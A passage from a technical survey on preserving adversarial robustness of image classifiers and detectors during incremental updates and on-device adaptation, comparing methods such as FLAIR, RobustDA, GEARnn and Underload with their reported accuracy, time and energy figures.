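| CAD | One prototype per class and attack | A second model and an estimator, then $N$ outputs per attack | Knows the original model but not the defence | Average falls from 94.5% to 78.2% over eight CIFAR-10 updates |
| AIR | No data, but a copy of the old model during updates | Nothing | Has the weights | PGD accuracy ends two points below joint training |
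| SSEAT | 1,000 images | Nothing | Black-box | Some loss likely, but 74–78% on five attacks at the end |
| DDeR | Feature mean and covariance per attack, and some old expert weights | Experts and a sentinel, then one router per attack | Not clearly stated | 67–70% on five attacks at the end |

CAD's update needs the fewest resources. On CIFAR-10, each new attack adds 6,400 weights, a download of about 26 KB. The device could even train these weights itself, because it receives the new examples ready-made and the backward pass stops at the classifier. Piechocki and colleagues needed 93 milliseconds per image to train a ResNet18 head on a Raspberry Pi 5. At that speed, four passes over 100 images would take 37 seconds, though CAD's network is much larger. However, the device has to store two full models and may have to run both on every image. A phone could do this with smaller networks, but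 anyone who can read its memory can also get the defence.

SSEAT's updates are also short, since twenty passes over 2,000 images are less work than one pass over CIFAR-10. An update with ten-step adversarial training would take at least four minutes on a Jetson TX2, by the earlier estimate for VGG16. The buffer takes 3 MB for CIFAR-10 images or 150 MB for uncompressed photographs at ImageNet size. These time and memory requirements make SSEAT the most practical of the four for updating a whole network on a small GPU board, if someone can supply the labels. Its robustness against an attacker who has the weights is unknown.

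AIR adds nothing to the deployed model, so the updated model fits on any device that could hold the old one. But a vendor would have to run the update on a server, because it involves full adversarial training plus extra passes. Each of the two sets of stand-ins needs a forward pass through the old model and a forward and backward pass through the new one, which adds about a third to the computation of ten-step training.

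DDeR trains 58,000 weights, while ordinary PGD training in the same comparison trains 82 million. But DDeR's peak training memory is 19.4 GB, only 14% less than that of PGD training. A phone that already stores the frozen CLIP model would need to download about 230 KB for the finished experts and routers. A microcontroller could not hold the CLIP model.

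## What do ordinary updates do to robustness?

Most updates to a deployed model have nothing to do with attacks. A camera maker might add a class for electric scooters or swap the network for a more accurate one. Such an update can remove much of the model's robustness, and a check of clean accuracy may miss the loss. In *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) trained a classifier on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, adding two at a time and using adversarial training at every stage. Two of the update methods they compared produced models with 62.9% clean accuracy, but one model had 26.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and the other had 19.6%.

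The accuracy figures in this section come from research classifiers, nearly all ResNet-18. In these tests, the attacker has the model's weights and can change each pixel by up to 8/255. Adversarial training on the new classes does not protect the old ones, even against this familiar attack, and can make the model forget them faster.

### Adversarial training speeds up forgetting

*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023) gave an early statement of the problem and introduced a method called TABA. A model that learns classes in stages has to remember the old classes and stay robust on them, although most of the old images are gone. A 2022 method had already combined adversarial training with class-incremental learning, but it relied on a huge set of unlabelled images that is no longer available because of privacy concerns.

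Mi, Tang and colleagues measured the effect in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2025) on Split-CIFAR10, which divides CIFAR-10 into five pairs of classes. The model learns one pair at a time while replaying a small, randomly chosen set of old images. At the end, it must choose among all ten classes. Robust accuracy in the table means accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| How the model learned | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
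|---|---|---|---|
| All classes at once | 91.8% | 79.3% | 50.9% |
| In pairs, 5,120 stored images | 83.3% | 61.9% | 27.3% |
| In pairs, 200 stored images | 48.8% | 28.2% | 17.9% |
| In pairs, nothing stored | 19.7% | 19.3% | 15.7% |

In the last row, the model correctly classifies little beyond the final two of the ten classes, which make up 20% of the test images. Storing 200 images adds only about two points of robust accuracy.

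Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 12.5 points when the model sees all classes at once, but by more than 20 when it learns them two at a time with replay. Mi and colleagues also measure forgetting, the average drop from a pair's best accuracy to its final accuracy. With 200 stored images, forgetting on clean images was 60.0 points under ordinary training and 80.6 under adversarial training. With 5,120 stored images, it was 15.4 and 37.7 points, respectively.

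The cause lies in how cross-entropy treats wrong answers. For each wrong class, training pushes the score down in proportion to the probability that the model gives that class:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_p}=f_p(x)$$

Here $h_p$ is the score of an old class $p$, and $f_p(x)$ is its probability. Suppose a model that has already learned cats is now learning trucks, and it gives a clean photograph of a truck a 5% chance of being a cat. An attack on the photograph could raise that to 60%. Training on the attacked version then pushes the "cat" score down twelve times as hard as training on the clean one. Repeated over thousands of truck pictures, this teaches the model to stop answering "cat".

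Attacked versions of stored cat pictures counteract this effect, but there are too few of them to offset it. The effect is strongest early in each stage, when the model has barely learned the new classes and attacks can easily make it mistake them for old ones.

Much of the damage comes from confusion between old and new classes. When Mi and colleagues gave the model the pair of classes each image belonged to, so that it only had to choose between those two, robust accuracy with 200 stored images rose from 17.9% to 44.3%. This is called the task-incremental setting, and it requires information that a street camera seldom has.

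### Correcting the scores of old classes

Mi and colleagues reduce the pressure on old classes by adjusting the scores during training. They subtract a correction $v_i$ from the score of each class $i$:

$$v_i=-\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}-\alpha_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of images of class $i$ in the current training data, including stored ones, and $\alpha_i$ is a tuning constant. Rare classes get a larger correction, and the old classes are rare because only a few of their images remain.

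For the second pair of Split-CIFAR10, the training data might contain 100 images of each old class and 5,000 of each new one. Leaving out the tuning constant, the correction subtracts 4.6 from an old class's score and 0.7 from a new one's. Suppose an attacked picture of a truck, a new class, scores 2 for "cat", an old class, and 1 for "truck". Counting only these two classes, the model gives "cat" a probability of 73%. After the correction, the scores are −2.6 and 0.3, and the probability of "cat" falls to 5%, so training hardly lowers the "cat" score. For a stored picture of a cat, the same correction makes "truck" look more likely, so training lowers the "truck" score more.

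Classes that have not yet appeared in the data get the average correction. Without it, training would suppress them before any of their examples arrived. The finished model uses its raw scores, so the correction adds no computation when the device is in use.

An older method, X-DER, effectively sets the correction for old classes to infinity while the model learns from new images. This prevents the pressure but also makes the new classes harder to learn. With adversarial training and 200 stored images, X-DER reached 16.8% robust accuracy on Split-CIFAR10, slightly less than plain replay.

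### Which old images to keep

Storing only a few old images also affects the attacks used in training. Mi and colleagues compared the attack gradients of a model that had learned all classes at once with those of a model that had learned them two at a time. The gradient directions differed considerably, though less with 5,120 stored images than with 200. They conclude that the model trained in stages overfits its few old images and so produces misleading gradients, which weakens the adversarial training.

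This evidence is suggestive at best, because two networks with different weights will have different gradients anyway. If the gradients were badly misleading, an attack that ignores them should do much better than PGD. AutoAttack, which includes such an attack, lowered the 200-image model's accuracy only from 17.9% to 16.9%.

Their remedy is to store images that are hard to attack. During training's ten-step PGD attack, they count the steps at which the model misclassifies each image, then choose at random among the images with a count below five. For example, an image misclassified from the seventh step onwards has a count of four and is eligible. Counting requires no extra attack because training already runs one.

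TABA selects images close to the boundary between classes, where attacks succeed most easily, and blends stored ones with new ones. In the original paper's tests on Split-CIFAR10 with 2,000 stored images, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.7% to 19.7%. Cho and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit. Their version of the same baseline reached 25.9% without TABA, while their version of TABA reached 18.5% with blending at the recommended setting and 24.2% with blending turned off. TABA has no public code, so their implementation may differ from the original.

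The choice of images probably matters less than either group suggests. In a 2023 preprint of their paper, Mi and colleagues tried their selection rule without the score correction, and robust accuracy barely changed (15.5% compared with 15.7%). Adding the rule to the correction raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points.

The table shows the combined effect of the correction and the selection rule when every class is a possible output. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

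| Dataset and stored images | PGD training | With both remedies | TRADES | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10, 200 | 28.2% / 16.9% | 35.7% / 18.2% | 22.4% / 15.5% | 43.3% / 18.4% |
| Split-CIFAR10, 5,120 | 61.9% / 26.7% | 64.3% / 30.5% | 20.4% / 16.2% | 39.8% / 22.0% |
| Split-CIFAR100, 500 | 11.9% / 5.5% | 24.1% / 6.7% | 7.6% / 5.1% | 23.2% / 7.5% |
| Split-CIFAR100, 2,000 | 18.8% / 7.0% | 31.9% / 9.2% | 9.5% / 5.0% | 28.7% / 11.0% |
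| Split-Tiny-ImageNet, 200 | – | – | 5.5% / 1.9% | 7.4% / 2.1% |
| Split-Tiny-ImageNet, 5,120 | – | – | 7.2% / 2.2% | 11.0% / 2.8% |

The remedies recover a good deal of clean accuracy but little robustness. On Split-Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes in ten stages, there is almost no robustness to recover. Some of the largest gains are also measured against a weak baseline, since plain TRADES did worse on Split-CIFAR10 with 5,120 stored images than with 200.

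The headline reduction in robust forgetting, of up to 34 points, comes from TRADES with 200 stored images. Forgetting fell from 65.0 to 30.8 points, but final accuracy under PGD rose only from 15.7% to 19.9%. These figures imply that the average of each pair's best robust accuracy fell from about 68% to 44%, so the model forgot less partly because it had learned less.

The preprint also reports a test that builds the score correction into the attack, which made the attack weaker. On Split-CIFAR10 with 200 stored images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.8% with the correction in the attack and 18.4% without it. The deployed model doesn't use the correction, so an informed attacker would leave it out, and 18.4% is the more reliable figure.

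### New classes change the slope around old images

A robust model's loss is usually flat around each image, so small pixel changes in any direction raise it only slowly. Cho and colleagues found that models lose this flatness for old classes as they learn new ones. They compared how each model's outputs responded to pixel changes right after it learned a set of classes and again at the end of training. On Split-CIFAR10, the average change in the gradient was 1.64 for plain adversarial training and 0.58 for their own method, FLAIR. The change in curvature was 2.18 for plain adversarial training and 0.67 for FLAIR.

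These numbers measure change rather than steepness, so a model whose loss became flatter would also score badly. Cho and colleagues present the link to lost robustness as a hypothesis, but their plots show the loss becoming less flat for the older methods.

To test whether existing tools could solve the problem, researchers built more than a dozen baselines. Some used plain adversarial training. Others added distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs. Most of the rest were standard continual-learning methods that used attacked images instead of clean ones.

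Distillation alone did badly because it works against the main training loss. An attack on a new image often raises the score of an old class. Cross-entropy pushes that score down, while distillation tries to keep it where the old model had it. FLAIR avoids the conflict by using the new labels to train only the outputs for new classes. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_t^{\text{new}}(x'),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_t^{\text{old}}(x'),f_{t-1}(x')\big)+\beta\,D(\Delta f_t,\Delta f_{t-1})$$

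Here $x'$ is the attacked image, $f_{t-1}$ is the model before the update, and $f_t^{\text{new}}$ and $f_t^{\text{old}}$ are the updated model's outputs for new and old classes. BCE, binary cross-entropy, judges each output separately, so raising "truck" doesn't require lowering "cat". The last part keeps the slope. $\Delta f$ is the difference between a model's outputs for the attacked and the clean image, and $D$ measures how far the two models' differences are apart. For a small alteration $\delta$,

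$$\Delta f=f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H(x)\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Matching $\Delta f$ therefore preserves the slope and curvature in the direction of the attack, without the expense of computing $H$. If an attack raises the old model's score for "cat" from 0.2 to 0.5, a new model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 matches it exactly. One that goes from 0.2 to 1.2 gets a penalty.

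FLAIR+ adds stronger image augmentation, such as random changes of colour and shape. Split-SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. iCaRL and LUCIR are continual-learning methods that Cho and colleagues adapted to attacked images. The results below are for 2,000 stored images, again with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second.

| Method | Split-CIFAR10 | Split-CIFAR100 | Split-SVHN |
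|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.7% / 23.9% | 19.3% / 7.2% | 62.8% / 18.6% |
| iCaRL | 57.8% / 25.9% | 36.5% / 8.2% | 76.5% / 17.1% |
| LUCIR | 62.9% / 26.1% | 23.9% / 7.7% | 61.0% / 20.3% |
| FLAIR | 63.8% / 27.7% | 38.7% / 13.5% | 80.8% / 29.8% |
| iCaRL, augmented | 55.4% / 26.6% | 34.8% / 13.6% | 79.8% / 32.1% |
| LUCIR, augmented | 61.5% / 29.8% | 29.0% / 10.7% | 72.5% / 26.1% |
| FLAIR+ | 61.3% / 30.1% | 38.0% / 14.4% | 83.8% / 40.1% |

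Clean accuracy can be a misleading guide to robustness. On Split-SVHN, iCaRL beats plain PGD training by almost 14 points on clean images but is slightly worse under attack. The contrast is greater without stored images. A distillation method related to iCaRL kept 58.0% clean accuracy and 3.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, while plain PGD training kept 19.1% and 6.5%.

FLAIR has a clear lead on Split-SVHN, but on the other two datasets much of its lead disappears when the older methods use the same augmentation. On Split-CIFAR10, FLAIR+ and augmented LUCIR are practically tied. When FLAIR's parts were tested without stored images, augmentation also added more accuracy than the slope term. Adding the slope term to the other two terms raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 15.8% to 17.0%, and augmentation then raised it to 20.5%.

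The results on MobileNetV2, an earlier network in the same family as MobileNetV3, are more relevant to small devices. With 2,000 stored images, FLAIR+ reached 28.1% under AutoAttack on Split-CIFAR10, slightly less than LUCIR's 29.0% without augmentation. FLAIR+ still led on Split-CIFAR100, with 12.3%, and on Split-SVHN, with 38.3%.

These updates take a long time. Cho and colleagues trained for 50 passes on each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. A pair has 10,000 images, so one update processes as many images as ten passes over the full dataset. The earlier VGG16 estimate for ten such passes was at least 46 minutes on a Jetson TX2. Replay and the old model's forward passes would add to that time. Most of their experiments used up to 6 GB of memory on a desktop graphics card.

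### Moving the weights only in safe directions

Penalties like FLAIR's discourage harmful changes to the weights, whereas gradient projection removes those changes from each update before it is applied. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adapted gradient projection to protect robustness as well as accuracy.

A hypothetical classifier with two inputs shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. Its weights are (2, 1), and it labels a picture "cat" when the score $2x_1+x_2$ is above zero. All the old cat pictures lie on one line through the origin, and one of them, (0.3, 0.4), scores 1.0. Training on a new task would change the weights by (7, 1), which is the sum of (3, 4), along that line, and (4, −3), at right angles to it. Projection discards (3, 4) and applies only (4, −3), so the weights become (6, −2). The old picture still scores 6 ×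 0.3 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.0, and every other picture on the line also keeps its score.

Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.2. Before the update, the worst attack lowers the score by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, to 0.4, and the answer is still "cat". After the update, it lowers the score by 0.2 × (6 + 2) = 1.6, to −0.6, so the answer is no longer "cat", even though the classifier's clean accuracy on old pictures has not changed.

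Ordinary projection requires $X\,\Delta W=0$ at each layer, where the rows of $X$ are the layer's inputs for old images and $\Delta W$ is the change in its weights. Ru and colleagues add a second condition for the slope:

$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial X_0}\,\Delta W=0$$

$X_0$ stands for the original pixels. If both conditions hold at every layer, old images keep both their outputs and the gradients of those outputs. In the two-input example, the second condition would forbid any update, because the slope of the score is the weights themselves. Larger layers leave more room for updates. Ru and colleagues use singular value decomposition to find the directions that matter most to the old images and leave the others free for learning, so the protection is approximate. Each new task adds protected directions, leaving less room to learn later tasks.

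The method stores these directions instead of old images, which suits a vendor that has to delete its data. For a layer with 512 inputs, 100 protected directions take about 205 KB at 32 bits per number.

To save computation, Ru and colleagues relax the second condition and preserve only the sum of the gradients over all pixels. They report that this works well enough in practice, although the sum can stay the same when individual gradients change a lot. For example, gradients of 2 and 1 have the same sum as gradients of 6 and −3, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack can move the score three times as far with the second pair. On four image benchmarks, including Split-CIFAR100, their method slowed the loss of robustness more than the alternatives did, even under strong attacks.

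The method can only preserve robustness that the model already has. Ru and colleagues pair it with defences that smooth the gradient, including single-step adversarial training. If that training had already caused catastrophic overfitting, preserving the gradient would help little.

### When a better version fails on old inputs

An update can replace a model with a better version without adding new classes. Average accuracy usually improves, but the new version can still misclassify some inputs that the old one classified correctly. These errors are called negative flips, and the robustness negative flips described earlier are their equivalent under attack. Angioni and colleagues found robustness negative flips even when updating to image classifiers with higher overall robustness.

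Suppose a vendor tests both versions on the same 100 images:

| Images | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Withstands attacks | Withstands attacks |
| 12 | Right until attacked | Withstands attacks |
| 5 | Withstands attacks | Right until attacked |
| 1 | Withstands attacks | Wrong without an attack |
| 2 | Right until attacked | Wrong without an attack |
| 36 | Right until attacked | Right until attacked |

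Robust accuracy rises from 50% to 56% because twelve images gain robustness and six lose it (robustness negative flips). Clean accuracy falls from 100% to 97% because three images are newly misclassified (ordinary negative flips). One image is in both groups, so eight images get worse in total. Such overlaps were very rare in the experiments of Angioni and colleagues, so a check for ordinary flips would miss nearly all the losses of robustness.

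Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training, fine-tunes the new version before release. It starts from a model $f^{\text{src}}$ that is already better on average and uses the old version $f^{\text{old}}$ as a second reference. For each attacked training image $x'$, the loss is

$$\gamma L\big(y,f(x')\big)+\alpha D\big(f(x'),f^{\text{src}}(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathbb{I}\big[f^{\text{old}}\text{ is right on }x'\big]\,D\big(f(x'),f^{\text{old}}(x')\big).$$

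The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1, and $D$ is half the squared distance between two sets of scores. The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and the second keeps the better model's improvements. The third pulls the new version towards the old one, but only where the old version is correct. Because the loss compares only outputs, the two versions can have different architectures.

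The third term roughly matches the definition of a flip. It checks whether the old version classifies $x'$ correctly, but the attack that produced $x'$ is also designed to mislead the new version. A different attack might have fooled the old version on the same image, so the new version sometimes learns to imitate robustness that the old version didn't have.

In tests on robust image classifiers, the method reduced both kinds of flip while improving accuracy and robustness. It did better than the competing methods, including a simpler combination of adversarial training and distillation from the old version alone, which was not very effective at preventing robustness flips. Angioni and colleagues also prove that adding a penalty for flips doesn't slow the usual rate at which a model improves with more training data, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular input will stay safe.

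The training clearly belongs on a server. As the loss is written, the attack has to raise all three terms, so each attack step needs gradients from three networks instead of one. The device receives only the finished model, which needs no extra memory and runs no slower. A vendor that skips this training can still count the flips before release by keeping a list of the test images on which the old version withstood attack and running fresh attacks on those images against the new version.

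## What has been run on real edge hardware?

The update times given so far for small boards are mostly estimates, because the adversarial training behind them ran on servers or emulated devices. *RobustDA* (Guo, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) ran adversarial updates on two real Jetson boards while the model's input images kept changing. Its method beat fourteen alternatives by an average of 11.41 percentage points in robust accuracy and 6.34 in clean accuracy, and it retrained roughly three to five times faster. This is good evidence that a board can keep part of its robustness in new surroundings. The attacker's limits never changed, however, so the experiment is weak evidence that a board can learn to resist a new kind of attack.

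Other hardware studies cover less of the task. Some adapt or train a model on the device with no attacker involved. One does its adversarial training on a server and uses the device only to run the trained model.

### A digit reader in new surroundings

The main test case is a WideResNet-16-2 with about 0.7 million weights that classifies digits. Before it is deployed from the server to the device, it has 97.59% clean accuracy and 88.46% robust accuracy. The device then receives unlabelled images from new domains, such as photographed house numbers instead of handwriting, and the model does worse on them.

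Domain adaptation methods are meant to recover the lost clean accuracy without labels. Tent, one of the lightest, adjusts only the normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network, to make the model's predictions more confident. Some versions of adversarial training also work without labels, but adding adversarial training to domain adaptation can lower clean accuracy. In one example from Guo and colleagues, it fell from 81.38% to 75.90%.

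Adversarial training was also slow, taking 17 to 135 times as long as Tent. If Tent needed ten seconds for a new domain, adversarial training would need about 3 to 22 minutes. Guo and colleagues give ten minutes as an example of the time a device might have.

### Separate adapters for robustness and for each domain

RobustDA tries to avoid the conflict by storing robustness and knowledge of each domain in different low-rank adapters. After $k$ domains, the weights of a layer are

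$$W=W_0+\alpha\hat B\hat A+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_jB_jA_j.$$

$W_0$ holds the weights that the server trained on clean images. $\hat B\hat A$ is the robust adapter, which the server trained on adversarial examples while keeping $W_0$ frozen. Each $B_jA_j$ is the adapter for one domain, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_j$ scale the adapters. When a new domain arrives, the device adds an adapter for it, then trains only that adapter and the robust one. As with ordinary LoRA, the device can merge all the adapters into $W_0$ before using the model.

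A new adapter could still interfere with the old ones, so training includes an orthogonality penalty. For domains $j$ and $k$, the penalty is

$$\|A_j^{\top}A_k\|_1,$$

the sum of the absolute values in the product, where the columns of each $A$ are the input directions that its adapter responds to. Suppose an old adapter responds to the direction (1, 0) and a new one to (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is 0.6, and an old input of (1, 0) also sets off the new adapter with a strength of 0.6. If training turns the new direction to (0, 1), both numbers fall to zero. An old input of (1, 0.5) would still set off the new adapter with a strength of 0.5, so the penalty reduces interference but can't rule it out. In the experiments, average accuracy on the earlier domains did not fall significantly after the model adapted to a new one.

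The adapters can be small. Guo and colleagues tried ranks from 2 to 16 and got the best clean and robust accuracy with rank 4. They suspect that larger adapters overfit the limited data from each domain.

### Training without labels

PGD needs a label for each image, and the device has none. RobustDA therefore uses the model's own predictions as pseudo-labels. To produce them, it switches off the robust adapter by setting $\alpha$ to zero, because robustness tends to reduce clean accuracy. It then chooses the $\beta_j$ that make the predictions on the new images most confident, and discards any image whose top class has a probability below a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, for example, it discards an image classified as a "7" with 72% probability. The tested thresholds ranged from 65% to 95%, and the highest gave the best results.

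A high confidence threshold removes answers the model is unsure of, but a model can be confident and wrong, especially after a step that selects for confidence. An attacker who can place images in the stream might exploit this, a risk covered in the next section.

The device runs ten-step PGD on the remaining images, with the robust adapter switched back on, and trains on the result. It also keeps a small pool of images that are hard to attack. The score of an image $x$ with pseudo-label $\hat y$ is the rise in its loss under attack:

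$$S(x)=\ell(x',\hat y)-\ell(x,\hat y)=\log\frac{p_{\hat y}(x)}{p_{\hat y}(x')}$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked version and $p_{\hat y}$ is the probability that the model gives the pseudo-label. An attack that lowers that probability from 90% to 80% gives a score of 0.12, and one that lowers it from 90% to 30% gives 1.10. The pool should keep the image that scores 0.12. The published algorithm inverts the ratio, so code that follows it literally would keep the most fragile images.

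The images in the pool act as anchors between the old data and the new. One part of the loss pulls the anchors' features towards those of images from the original training set, and another pulls the features of all the new images towards the anchors. The full objective adds both parts to the adversarial training loss and the orthogonality penalty. The device must store some of the original training images to compute the first part, and a vendor may not be able to ship them for privacy reasons.

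### Thirty domains on two boards

Guo and colleagues used five digit datasets, two for the original training data and three for the new domains. They drew ten random samples from each of the three and alternated between the datasets to make a sequence of 30 domains. The sequence therefore contained only three new sources of images, each appearing ten times. This resembles a camera that goes through day and night repeatedly, and it is easier than 30 different environments.

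Of the fourteen competing methods, three only perform domain adaptation, six add adversarial training to one of those three, and five were designed to do both. Every method started from the same weights and had the same time to retrain. The average lead of 11.41 points in robust accuracy includes the three methods that don't target robustness, so the lead over the methods that do is probably smaller. In another comparison, on digits, the lead ranged from 3.37 to 10.75 points for VGG-11 and from 7.41 to 13.21 for WideResNet-16-2.

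For the timings, they let the other methods train until they reached similar robust accuracy, and left out the ones that never came close. These are the average results on the two boards:

| | Jetson AGX Xavier | Jetson Nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cores | 512 | 128 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 4 GB |
| Images per batch | 100 | 20 |
| RobustDA's retraining speed | 2.93 times as fast | 5.42 times as fast |
| Memory saved by RobustDA | 79 MB | 35 MB |
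| Remaining lead in robust accuracy | 3.88 points | 3.76 points |

The speed-up is useful, especially on the weaker board. The memory savings are less than 1% of either board's memory. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the two networks and expect larger savings on vision transformers. They may be right about weights and gradients, but adapters save little of the memory that PGD needs for activations. Guo and colleagues did not measure energy, so how much battery the training uses is unknown.

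### How much robustness is left?

In a test of the method's parts on the digit reader, the full version reached 81.49% clean accuracy and 47.26% robust accuracy. Adversarial training alone did worst on both measures, and adding the orthogonality penalty improved both considerably. Aligning the features then raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, and scoring images for the pool brought robust accuracy back up.

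The 47.26% is low compared with the model's 88.46% on its original data. Under attacks within the familiar pixel limit, the model gets more than half of the images wrong, including some it would get wrong without an attack. The update is still worthwhile, because the adapted model was on average 17.20 points more robust than the unadapted one across the attacks tested on this network.

The seven attacks are not very varied. PGD, APGD, TPGD, FGSM, BIM and FAB all use the model's weights, while Square only submits queries, up to 5,000 per image. On the digits, every attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255, the same limit as in training. Guo and colleagues report accuracy for each attack separately, but not union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all seven attacks. To test an update against a new kind of attack on the same boards, they would have had to introduce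 one, such as warping or colour shifts, partway through the sequence.

### Ten hours to grow a network

In *Growing Efficient Accurate and Robust Neural Networks on the Edge*, Sundaresha and Shanbhag (2024) measured energy use on a Jetson Xavier NX with 8 GB of memory. They trained complete networks on the board to withstand natural corruptions such as snow, blur and JPEG artefacts. They did not test the models against adversarial attacks, and they use "robust" to mean accurate on corrupted images.

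Their method, GEARnn, starts with a very small network and trains it on clean images. It then widens the layers once, where extra width lowers the loss most, and trains the larger network on clean images too. It trains on randomly distorted copies, which take more computation to process, only in the last phase. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results on the board for networks with 8–9% of the usual number of weights. The middle row for each network shows the same final design trained on distorted images from the start.

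| Network and training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, clean images only | 67.9% | 40.5% | 714 min | 187 kJ |
| VGG-19, distorted images throughout | 70.1% | 56.7% | 2,016 min | 678 kJ |
| VGG-19, GEARnn | 67.6% | 53.6% | 884 min | 328 kJ |
| MobileNet, clean images only | 68.6% | 39.5% | 744 min | 166 kJ |
| MobileNet, distorted images throughout | 69.2% | 54.8% | 1,333 min | 586 kJ |
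| MobileNet, GEARnn | 67.4% | 52.4% | 690 min | 216 kJ |

GEARnn loses two or three points of accuracy but saves about half or more of the time and energy. On CIFAR-10, it grew a small VGG-19 in 596 minutes using 155 kJ (43 watt-hours), nearly three full charges of a typical phone battery. Even this more efficient method would therefore need a plugged-in device.

The saving may not carry over to adversarial training. Sundaresha and Shanbhag say it arises because clean images and the average natural corruption both consist mainly of low frequencies, meaning broad, gradual changes across the picture. Training on clean images is therefore a good start for learning the corruptions. Adversarial changes are mostly high-frequency, and the researchers warn that clean training may not help with them.

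Their timings can be used to check the earlier estimates. The clean-only runs make 160 passes over 50,000 images, which works out to about 45 minutes for ten passes with the small VGG-19. With ten-step attacks, the same update would take nearly six hours, using the earlier factor of 7.7. The 46-minute minimum was for VGG16 on a Jetson TX2, a much larger network on an older board, so the actual time there would probably be many times higher than that minimum.

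### A detector trained on a server

An attack on an object detector can slow it down instead of changing what it detects, and a late detection can be as bad as a wrong one when a car has to brake. Detectors such as the YOLO family propose many overlapping boxes, then remove duplicates by comparing the boxes with each other, a step called non-maximum suppression. A latency attack alters the image so that the network proposes thousands of boxes around objects that don't exist. Once there are enough boxes, the comparison time grows with the square of their number, so ten times as many boxes take a hundred times as long.

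In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained detectors against such attacks. Their method, Underload, takes a standard trained detector and continues training it on images altered by four-step PGD. The alterations raise the network's confidence that a region contains an object, mostly in the background, where false objects are easiest to create. This is in effect a single incremental update, but the training ran on a workstation with eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, and the Jetson boards only ran the finished detectors.

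The device does influence the training through its measured speed. If $|C|$ is the number of boxes, the time for removing duplicates has to fit into what is left after the network itself has run:

$$\alpha\frac{|C|^2}{S_{\text{IoU}}}+\beta\frac{|C|}{B}<T-T_{\text{backbone}}$$

$S_{\text{IoU}}$ is the speed at which the device compares boxes, $B$ is the bandwidth between its processor and GPU, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to measurements. At 30 frames per second, the total time $T$ is 33.3 milliseconds. If the network takes 15 of those milliseconds, about 18 remain. The largest $|C|$ that satisfies the inequality sets the target for training, so a vendor with several boards may want a different model for each.

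The attacks use gradients from a detector, so an attacker needs the detector's weights or a good substitute. The table shows the time per image under Overload, one of the three latency attacks tested, with the detectors running on NVIDIA's TensorRT software.

| Detector and board | Normal image | Attacked, standard model | Attacked, after Underload |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, Orin NX | 19.2 ms | 87.7 ms | 19.9 ms |
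| YOLOv5s, Xavier NX | 30.8 ms | 418.5 ms | 31.0 ms |
| YOLOv8s, Orin NX | 18.2 ms | 21.7 ms | 18.1 ms |
| YOLOv8s, Xavier NX | 42.2 ms | 45.7 ms | 40.3 ms |

In Wang and colleagues' main result, the Underload defence raised a detector's speed under attack on the Orin NX from 13 to 43 frames per second. The defence made YOLOv5s much faster under attack, while the newer YOLOv8s had barely slowed down without it. YOLOv8s still needs the defence for accuracy. On PASCAL-VOC, a standard detection dataset, the Overload attack cut its mean average precision from 82.5% to 7.7%, and Underload raised it to 66.5%. The defence also lowered precision on normal images by almost ten points, to 72.6%.

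These results support training on a server and testing on the device. The timings had to be measured on the boards, because the same attack slows different hardware by very different amounts. However, all three attacks create false objects in similar ways, and the training attack closely imitates them. The experiment does not include a later update for a different kind of attack.

### Adapting only when conditions change

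An adversarial update takes a lot of computation, so a device should run one only when there is a reason to. *EmbodiTTA* (Ma, Kwon and Ma, 2025) tested a trigger for ordinary, non-adversarial adaptation on a Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory. In its example of a robot, an unadapted model's accuracy fell from 94% to 49% when the camera moved from indoor to outdoor scenes, although the objects were the same. Accuracy was fairly steady before and after the move, so most adaptation during those periods would have wasted energy.

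EmbodiTTA watches the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. Since single images vary a lot, it keeps a running average:

$$E_t=0.995\,E_{t-1}+0.005\,x_t$$

The device keeps a running average of the entropy of its predictions and starts adapting when that average rises by more than five times its normal fluctuation. If entropy jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and stays there, the average reaches 0.44 after 100 images. In ten shuffled sequences of 15 natural corruptions, the detector averaged 1.2 missed changes and 0.1 false alarms per sequence. The average detection delay was 459 images.

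With one image per batch, EmbodiTTA processed 10,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images on the board in 239 seconds, while EATA-C, which adapts continually, took 453 seconds. EmbodiTTA also used 47.2% less energy than EATA-C. Its accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 59.5% without adaptation, and its peak memory was 414 MB for a ResNet-50. EmbodiTTA changes only the normalisation layers, but its backward pass crosses nearly the whole network, as PGD's must, so the memory figure is a rough guide to what one PGD step on a single image would need.

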